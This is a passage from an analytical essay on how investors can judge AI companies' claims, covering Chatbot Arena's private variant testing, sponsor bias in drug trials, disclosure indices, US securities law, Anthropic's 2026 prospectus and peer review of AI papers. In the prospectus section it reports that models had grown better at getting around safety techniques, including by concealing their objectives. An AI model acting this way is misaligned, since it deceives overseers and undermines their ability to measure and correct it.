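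"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the one they chose. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images is included.

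Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they measured the effect of selection by submitting their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, though not the count of 27. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It called the gap between the identical copies ordinary statistical noise. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It calculated that a developer who tested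 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

LMArena is right about the simulation. The paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. But the point about noise doesn't answer the objection, because noise is what lets a developer gain by picking the highest score among equally good models.

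The remaining disagreement is mostly about how large the random error is. The top score among 50 equally good models should exceed their true score by 2.25 times the error, so a gain of 11 points implies an error of about 5. With that error, the best of 27 would gain about 10 points. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those were the usual 95% margins, the error was about 10 points and the best of 27 would gain about 20. Random error halves when the number of votes quadruples, so a developer who picks the top model early, after fewer votes, gains more. These figures all assume equally good models, and Meta's real gain is unknown.

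New votes remove the luck gradually. If a score combined 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it, half of the lucky excess would remain. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. That would help investors, who are likely to see the score in the first days after a launch. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to go further and publish every variant's score permanently.

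Meta's variants surely differed, so choosing among them also finds one that Arena's visitors really do prefer. LMArena considers this a good thing. Investors have to ask whether paying customers would prefer it too. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the final training examples taken from Arena contests. On 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the version with no Arena examples won 23.5% of comparisons against an older Llama model, and the 70% version won 49.9%. On a general-knowledge test, the 70% version scored slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. LMArena objected that an AI model judged the answers to the 500 prompts, whereas people vote on Arena. Even so, the experiment is decent evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's score on one test without improving the model in general.

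Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which sells its own models and had entered some on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena depends on developers for the models it ranks. These interests are a reason to check both sets of figures, and the arithmetic supports part of each.

### What drug research found about sponsors

Nobody has measured how much AI companies' interests bias their published results overall. The best evidence from a comparable field comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 papers on the effects of this funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

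Studies with company sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 studies without a company sponsor found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often.

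Those studies didn't look worse by the usual standards. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or in how selectively they reported outcomes, and the sponsored studies were better at concealing who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks had missed the source of the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possible sources, including how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study and describes the results. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative. Part of the gap may not be bias, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

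The size of the effect depends on the field and the comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 16 times higher for papers with industry ties. A ratio of odds can be much larger than the ratio of percentages. For example, if 20% of independent papers were favourable, odds 16 times higher would mean that 80% of papers with industry ties were, which is four times the rate.

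Readers therefore can't use the figure of 1.27 to decide how much to discount AI charts. Reviewers could calculate it because medicine has many independent studies to compare with the sponsored ones, but hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies can train the largest models. The bias in AI could be larger, since drug companies usually have to register a trial before it starts and AI companies don't have to register training runs. But customers can test an AI model the day it is released, while repeating a drug trial can take years.

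The finding about methods is more useful to an investor. An AI company can fit its curve correctly and label both axes, but still compare its model with one it was bound to beat, such as last year's version of a rival's model. The earlier checks on axes and curves would not detect this.

### How much AI companies disclose

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions, made others stricter and added companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

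Twelve of the 13 companies published test results of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, although a model trained on the questions can score well without much ability. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM and Writer, a business-software company, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. They were also the only two to disclose what their models cost, which was about $10 million for an IBM model and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's.

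These results fit Verrecchia's theory better than simple unravelling. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned no more than 3 of the 34 points available for disclosing data, compute and other inputs, yet they had some of the strongest models of 2025. An investor who took their lack of disclosure as a sign of weakness would have been wrong. They probably had more to lose by disclosing than IBM, whose models were much smaller and cheaper. Demand from buyers also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as much on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues give more weight to each company's own choice, because companies in similar positions differed so much.

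*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the same 24 questions to every model, which avoids the problem of changing questions. It covers 41 releases that anyone can download and, in 10 model families, compares each release with the one before. Disclosure about initial training fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Only two of the 41 releases met the standard for disclosing training compute, although some others gave partial figures. These developers had already given their models away, so they might seem to have less reason for secrecy than companies that sell access.

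### Advertising or costly disclosure

A sceptic can read the companies' publications as advertising, because nearly all the companies publish test results that help sell their models, while far fewer publish results about risks or let outsiders repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues also point out that companies have a marketing incentive to publish scores.

But some publications gave rivals useful information. When DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022, it told every competitor how to reach the same loss with less compute. It could have advertised the better model and kept the recipe secret. OpenAI's chief scientist likewise accepted that releasing its loss figures in November 2026 would help competitors. A company that gives away this kind of advantage has usually measured something real, because although a false recipe would waste its rivals' money, the first rival to try it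 would expose the company.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report was good publicity for the company, but its forecasts were accurate, and it included the formulas behind them, which other laboratories could learn from. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. The scaling charts showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers couldn't tell what the model had cost to train.

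A disclosure can be incomplete even when the company gives up a lot to make it. A company can publish every detail of its best training run and never mention three that failed. For any result, an investor should ask whether the company would have published it if it had turned out badly. Marin answered that question for its largest models by publishing its forecasts before it knew the results.

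## What the company is legally answerable for

A company that shows investors only its best training run may be breaking the law, depending on where the chart appears and what the company says about it. Under US law, a false figure in a prospectus can make the company liable even if everyone at the company believed it. If the same figure appears in a launch post, an investor usually has to prove that someone lied or was reckless.

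### Launch posts, interviews and pitch decks

The broadest rule is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers false statements of material fact made in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also covers true statements that mislead because they leave something out. Shares in a private company are securities, so the rule applies to a slide in an OpenAI pitch deck as well as to a remark by Google's chief executive.

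An investor who sues under the rule must prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless, that the investor relied on the statement, and that the falsehood caused a loss. The mislabelled bars at GPT-5's launch would make a poor fraud case, because OpenAI seems to have drawn them wrongly by accident and soon corrected them. The SEC can bring its own cases without showing that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

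An investor's reliance on a statement is easier to prove for some documents than for others. When a company's shares trade on an exchange, courts usually presume that the price reflects its public statements, so a shareholder doesn't have to prove they read the launch post. A private company's shares have no such market price, so an investor has to show that the post affected their decision to buy. This is easier to show for a pitch deck, because the company gave the investor the slides in order to sell shares. Large investors can also demand written warranties that certain facts are true, and can enforce them without proving fraud.

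In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A company that never mentions its three failed training runs is probably safe, but if it tells investors that its runs "have consistently matched our forecasts", the failures make that statement misleading.

When a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, publicity before it files a prospectus can count as an illegal offer. Anthropic (2026) kept its June 1 announcement of a confidential draft filing short for this reason. The announcement cites Rule 135, which permits a few basic facts about a planned offering, and states that it is "not an offer to sell securities". An SEC rule lets such a company keep publishing the factual information it ordinarily gives customers, but the rule doesn't cover forecasts. A launch post with measured scores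 is therefore safer at that stage than one with a curve projected into next year.

### Material facts and vague praise

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be, but it set no numerical threshold. Suppose a laboratory worth $1 trillion would lose half its value if its next model were no better than the last, and it sees a 10% chance of that happening. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the risk could well be material even though it will probably not happen.

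Courts also dismiss claims over vague praise such as "Scaling is going wonderfully," which they call puffery, reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A statement like "Each tenfold increase in compute has cut our loss by 0.11" isn't puffery, because the company's records could prove it false. Friar's statement that OpenAI's revenue tracks its compute also came with yearly figures that could be right or wrong.

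An AI company's biggest claims often carry the least legal risk. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quotes a Reuters report on a draft in which Anthropic bet that AI would change the global economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. That claim gives investors little information, and a court would probably treat it as opinion or puffery, so an investor who bought shares because of it would have little to sue over.

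A company can be liable for a misleading claim even if it adds "we believe." In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. If a company writes "we believe this trend will continue" after its own researchers have reported that the trend has stopped, it may be liable for that sentence.

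### The stricter rule for a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue over the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They can sue if the filing, when it took effect, contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute". Buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the filing.

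Suppose an investor buys a share in the offering for $100 and sells it for $60 after the company admits that its chart was wrong. The starting point for damages is $40. If the company proves that $25 of the fall came from a general drop in AI shares, it owes $15.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Each of the 22 banks in Anthropic's offering therefore has a reason to question the company about its claims. The banks can check contracts and interview engineers, but they are unlikely to repeat a training run.

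Silence is also riskier where rules on required content apply, because they require a company to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. If a laboratory's recent models had stopped improving and it expected customers to leave, it might have to disclose this even if it showed no chart.

### Forecasts and the safe harbour

In 1995, Congress gave companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, though the SEC can still bring a case. The safe harbour blocks a lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

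The statute's protection for forecasts excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also covers only companies that file regular reports with the SEC, so a private laboratory's pitch deck doesn't qualify. The company with the shortest public record therefore gets the least protection. Once it has listed its shares, its later forecasts can qualify.

Warnings still help protect a company in an offering, under an older doctrine that judges call "bespeaks caution". In 1993 a federal appeals court applied it to a prospectus for bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also warned in detail why it might not. The court upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit because a reasonable investor who read the warnings would not have relied on the forecast. A general warning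 that the future is uncertain gives much less protection, and a warning that something may happen gives none if it has already happened.

Suppose a laboratory shows a curve through eight points. It measured six of them and projected the other two, at ten and a hundred times the size of its largest training run. The law treats the measured points differently from the projected ones.

| Where the chart appears | The six measured points | The two projected points |
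|---|---|---|
| Private company's launch post or pitch deck | Rule 10b-5 applies; an investor must prove intent or recklessness | No safe harbour; specific warnings help |
| Listed company's launch post | The same | Safe harbour available |
| Prospectus for an initial public offering | Section 11 applies; the company is liable even for an honest error | No safe harbour; specific warnings help |

If the laboratory drew all eight points as identical dots, it would lose much of its legal protection. Readers would mistake the last two, which are projections, for measurements, and no warning about the future can excuse a false measurement, because it is a misstatement of fact. Marking the projections with hollow dots and a dashed line, and explaining how the laboratory made them, reduces the legal risk and makes the chart easier to judge.

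A projection can become misleading when new results arrive. If the company has already trained the model at ten times the compute and the loss came out above the curve, it can't safely keep showing the old projection with a warning that results "may differ". An investor can ask the company whether it has trained any model within the projected range. A false answer would fall under Rule 10b-5.

### Cases over false claims about AI

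Regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI-washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers, which together paid $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, and the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both cases relied on rules for investment advisers, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an AI developer's charts.

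Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, settled with the SEC in January 2025 over its claim that the system removed the need for people to take orders. Most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine.

In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did much of the work by hand. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was effectively zero. Nate was a private company, and the alleged lies concerned the automation rate, which investors were using to judge the technology.

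Shareholders sued Apple two months later, alleging that it had promoted new AI features for its assistant Siri in 2024 without a working prototype and had misled investors about when the features would be ready. The case is closer to a dispute over a forecast, because Apple was describing a product it had not yet released.

None of these five cases concerned a scaling chart or a benchmark curve. Four were about whether a product already did what the company said, a question that former employees or customers could often answer. To show that a loss curve was false, an investor would need training logs that only the company holds. A court can order the company to hand them over, but in most securities suits only after a judge has decided that the complaint is strong enough to proceed. The SEC can demand records earlier. A lawsuit or investigation is one of the few ways outsiders can see a company's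 internal measurements against its wishes, though usually long after the investment.

### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's registration statement of October 26, 2026 carries a notice, as all such documents do, that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read filings and ask for changes, but they don't guarantee that the contents are true, and it is a crime to claim that the agency has approved a filing. The cover also warns that the document "is not complete and may be changed". Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO* that the price range, the number of shares and third-quarter revenue were blank. Section 11 applies to the text as it stands when the registration takes effect, so an investor should compare the amendments instead of relying on the first version.

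The filing ties Anthropic's income closely to progress in its models. *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that models released in the six months to the end of September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. If improvement slowed, Anthropic could lose its main source of sales within a few quarters. But the figure doesn't show that customers paid for greater ability. Some may have switched models to save money, since Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

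Anthropic's spending commitments run for much longer. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, writes that many customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment, while the company owes minimum payments for computing whether or not it uses the capacity. Fried quotes an investor who counted $637 billion of computing commitments, and Mowshowitz had counted roughly $800 billion. The first amendment, on November 2, settled the figure at about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic plainly expects large returns from compute, but the size of its commitments is not evidence that it will get them.

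The risk factors, where a company must explain what could go wrong, fill about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". If models can hide bad behaviour from a test, an improving score on any safety chart may partly reflect better hiding.

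Commentators disagree about how much such warnings reveal. A commentary on the website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand, but a risk factor is a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

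A company faces legal liability mostly for warning too little. Adding a risk factor takes little effort and may defeat a later lawsuit, so a company has good reason to list even remote dangers. A warning alone is therefore weak evidence that management expects the event. Specific admissions about things that have already happened are stronger evidence, because they give investors a reason to pay less and do more than protect the company against bad luck.

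In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), guest columnist Jason Bloomberg counted 88 risk factors in the prospectus and found none that explicitly covered diseconomies of scale, meaning a rise in the average cost of each unit as a company grows. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment that it had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at prices significantly higher than under its multiyear contracts. This is one example of growth raising costs, but it doesn't establish Bloomberg's broader claim, because the cost per unit could fall again as the multiyear contracts replace the short-term ones.

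### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic's statements about AI speeding up its own research changed twice in 15 days. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for extra precautions. One threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. It must be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

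In its amendment of November 2, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions and found that Anthropic based the determination on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it expected from future models, not on results from the models it already had. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had said in a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

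The two documents are compatible because the report covers only Mythos 5.2, while the determination in the amendment also depends on later models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This makes sense as a safety measure because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so precautions based on the trend would come late.

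Anthropic's determination rests partly on a forecast, though, while "met" sounds to an investor like a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so outsiders have little to test. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than double, although METR, which saw the unredacted version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. An investor would find it hard to argue that the wording was misleading, because Anthropic disclosed that the determination rested on expectations.

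The announcement appears among the risk factors and may bring costly precautions. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, reaching the threshold early is also good news for shareholders, so the announcement's place among the risk factors doesn't show that Anthropic was admitting something against its interest.

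A smaller change in the same passage gives firmer evidence. In October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. Courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred, so a company's lawyers have good reason to insist on a correction like this one, which tells investors about a past failure.

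### Audited money and untested models

The effect of liability is clearest in financial figures. A registration statement must include annual accounts examined by an independent auditor, who can be liable for them under Section 11. Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo points out, but they follow accounting rules and the company is still answerable for them.

On September 30, 2026, Gruber wrote that Anthropic would feed the press stories about being profitable but would not make such claims in writing. Less than a month later, the company reported in writing an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. The sceptics were partly right, though, because the next amendment showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. Earlier press reports had given an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for that quarter, or a profit of about $1.8 billion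 on revenue of $16.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, and the loss in the amendment included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Both figures may be accurate, but only the filing explained the loss.

Investors can sometimes check one company's filing against another's. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts its offering and Anthropic's as the first two very large ones of the AI boom. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, so the deal matters to investors in both. Fried reports that the payments were $1.25 billion a month when SpaceX filed, and that Anthropic's filing shows them rising to $3.1 billion a month, for a total of up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The monthly figures differ because the companies expanded the deal. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the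 total isn't guaranteed income for SpaceX.

Securities law requires technical expertise behind disclosures in some industries, but not behind an AI company's loss curves or other charts of model ability. A mining company that discloses how much ore it has, for example, must base the figure on the work of a qualified professional, who may be an employee but must meet set standards of experience and professional membership. An AI company could hire an independent laboratory to measure the points on a chart and name it in the prospectus, with its consent, as having certified them. Section 11 would then make the laboratory answerable for its measurements, much as it makes an auditor answerable for the accounts.

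## What peer review would add

Scientists usually rely on peer review rather than certified measurements, and critics of AI companies often treat a lack of peer review as a reason for doubt. How much this matters depends on what reviewers do with a paper and how often they find its mistakes.

### From submission to publication

A journal usually sends a paper to two to four referees, who can ask for the underlying data, further experiments, error bars, a fairer comparison or a more modest claim. The researchers answer in writing, often over several rounds, and the editor can hold the paper back until the answers are good enough. A referee who saw a scaling chart could ask how many training runs the company had left out, and recommend rejection if it refused to say. An investor can ask the same question, but a company with plenty of other investors doesn't have to answer.

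AI conferences review papers on a fixed schedule. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 timetable of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers submitted papers by May 28, saw their first reviews on August 3, had a week to respond, and learned the decision on September 28. A week is long enough to clear up a misunderstanding or run a small experiment, but not to train a new series of models.

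Each reviewer handles several papers and typically spends a few hours on each. The 2021 review form asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Only the description of a 5 mentioned checking them carefully. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another leading conference, told its reviewers in 2026 to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices. Researchers often use an appendix to give the details of how they fitted a curve.

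A report that a company posts on launch day skips these steps. The company's own staff check it, and they must finish by the launch. Many experts may examine it afterwards, and viewers did spot the mislabelled bars at GPT-5's launch, but the company can ignore their questions.

| | Journal | AI conference | Company report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks it first | Specialists picked by an editor | Usually three to five reviewers | Company staff |
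| Time to a decision | Often six months or more | About four months | Up to the company |
| What they can demand | New experiments, data, weaker claims | Explanations and small additions | Whatever the company allows |
| Who can refuse to publish | The editor | The conference's chairs | The company |

### Why AI researchers stopped waiting for journals

In computer science, the conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. Kim and colleagues note that many computer science researchers rank the top conferences as high as journals or higher. Journals were too slow for a field where methods could be out of date within a year, and many charged readers for access. In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in protest at these charges and backed a free online rival. In 2018, thousands of AI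 researchers pledged not to write or review for a new subscription journal from the publisher of *Nature*.

When even four months began to seem slow, researchers started posting papers on arXiv, a free preprint server that physicists had used since 1991. Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, quotes an observer who thinks that in AI the server is arguably taking over the role of journals and conferences, so that a paper there can confer status by itself. It shouldn't confer much, because the server's moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like scholarly work but don't check its results. If a pitch deck describes a finding as "published on arXiv", that means little more than that the company put it online.

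Acting on results before peer review can save a lot of money. DeepMind posted the Chinchilla results as a preprint in March 2022 and presented them at NeurIPS about eight months later. A laboratory planning a $100 million training run that spring could have spent $43 million to $75 million less by using the preprint instead of waiting for review, based on later estimates of how much compute the new recipe saves. But mistakes also spread faster without review, as the faulty 2020 advice on model size did.

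### When two committees judged the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reported on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues reported on the larger 2021 experiment.

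| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees disagreed on only 23% of papers, largely because both rejected most of the papers. If the organisers had run the process again, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed. The committees agreed even less about the best work. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee picked out for special attention in 2021, both picked only three.

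Much of this disagreement was about taste. In 48% of their answers about papers that had split the committees, senior reviewers told the organisers that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. These cases matter more to investors than differences in taste, because investors need to know whether a curve is right.

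Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores came from personal opinion. They also followed the papers for seven years and found that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than accuracy, though, so these results are weak evidence of how many errors the reviewers caught.

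The inconsistency doesn't seem to have grown much with the field. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, a third leading conference, from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend, while submissions grew 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat underestimated disagreement, so the true rate is probably a little higher.

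Imagine a conference that accepts 25% of sound papers and 15% of papers with a serious error. These rates are invented, but with them, an investor who was 80% sure that a paper was sound should become about 87% sure after an acceptance and about 78% sure after a rejection. A conference that caught more errors would justify a larger change in confidence. A rejection is very weak evidence of a serious error when the conference also rejects most sound papers.

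### One scaling paper with review and one without

Most scaling charts are based on two papers. Kaplan and colleagues left theirs as a preprint, while Hoffmann and colleagues submitted the Chinchilla paper to NeurIPS 2022, where it passed peer review and won an outstanding paper award.

Both papers contained an important mistake, and in both cases outsiders took about two years to correct it. In March 2022, DeepMind overturned Kaplan's advice on model size with new training runs. Porian and colleagues (2024) later traced the error mainly to the 2020 paper's method of counting compute for small models and to training settings that suited some model sizes better than others. A referee might have asked about those settings, but someone would have had to train more models to show that they mattered.

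The Chinchilla reviewers had an easier error to catch. With only a calculator, one of them could have worked out that the confidence interval was impossibly narrow for the number of training runs behind it. After reviewers accept a paper, nobody is responsible for rechecking its numbers.

This comparison covers only two papers. The reviewers may also have improved the Chinchilla paper in ways that were not recorded. Its main conclusion held up better than Kaplan's, but DeepMind's larger and better-designed experiments probably explain that better than the review does.

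### Google's chip-design paper

A leading journal can also publish a claim that outsiders can't test. In June 2021 *Nature* published a paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google about arranging the components of a computer chip. They reported that their AI method took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on every key measure. *Nature* published a favourable commentary alongside it by Andrew Kahng, a chip design specialist at the University of California, San Diego.

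Readers couldn't repeat the main comparison because it used Google's own chip designs, which were secret. After Google released some of its code in 2022, Kahng's group rebuilt the missing parts and tried the method on public designs. In 2023 the group reported that an older search technique and commercial software generally did better. Kahng retracted the commentary that September because of new information about Google's methods, and *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question.

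Google objected that the San Diego group had used far less computing power and had skipped pretraining, in which the system first practises on other chips. Skipping pretraining would have been a serious flaw, since learning from earlier chips was central to the method. But the group pointed out that Google had said on its own code page that results without pretraining were comparable to those in the paper. In September 2024 *Nature* finished its investigation, removed the warning and published an addendum, and Google released a pretrained version of the system.

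Google says it has used the method for several generations of its own AI chips. It would have little reason to do so if the layouts were bad, so the method probably works well enough for Google. Specialists still disagreed about the paper's larger claim, that the method matched or beat the alternatives, more than three years after the referees approved the paper. Releasing a few chip designs and the pretrained system in 2021 would have helped more than better refereeing, because Google's critics could then have run the comparison themselves.

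### What referees got from DeepSeek

Peer review did more for DeepSeek-R1, a model its Chinese developer released with a preprint in January 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the release made the US stock market plummet. *Nature* published a reviewed version of the paper that September. According to Nature Asia (2025), DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning through pure reinforcement learning, which reduced the human input it needed.

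Eight referees examined the paper, and *Nature* published their reports with it. They asked DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to explain more about its training data and safety. They also raised the possibility that the training data had included the test questions. DeepSeek described how it had tried to prevent this and added results on tests published after the model's release, which could not have been in the training data. It also added a safety section comparing R1 with rival models.

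The published paper put the cost of turning DeepSeek's existing base model into R1 at $294,000, or about 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. The base model itself had cost about another $6 million, and neither figure included salaries or failed experiments.

The referees also got an answer to a commercially important suspicion. Some people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have made the low cost less impressive. In documents released with the paper, Scientific American reports, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output. They acknowledged that the web pages used for the base model included some AI-generated text. The referees couldn't inspect all the training data, so readers still had to trust DeepSeek on this. But DeepSeek had now given a specific answer in the scientific record,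 and it would be very damaging if that answer were later found to be false.

In an editorial, *Nature* urged other companies to submit their models for peer review. It argued that a technical report only passes information one way, whereas in peer review a referee can question the company and an editor makes sure that it answers. Companies that choose their own tests can choose ones that make their models look good. *Nature* added that review requires a company to support its claims with evidence, but not to give away its secrets. As a publisher, *Nature* has an interest in receiving such papers, but the R1 example supports its argument.

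Some scientists thought the referees should have asked for more. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* introduces a commentary by a critic who thought the R1 paper still said too little about the training data, was hard to reproduce and tested safety too narrowly. These complaints are fair, since nobody could rebuild R1 from the paper alone. But anyone could download the finished model and test its abilities without help from DeepSeek or *Nature*, so the review was most useful for questions that such tests couldn't settle.

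### How much preprints change in medicine

Nobody has systematically compared AI companies' reports with peer-reviewed versions, because so few exist. In medicine, where thousands of preprints have later appeared in journals, studies have found that papers usually change little between the two versions.

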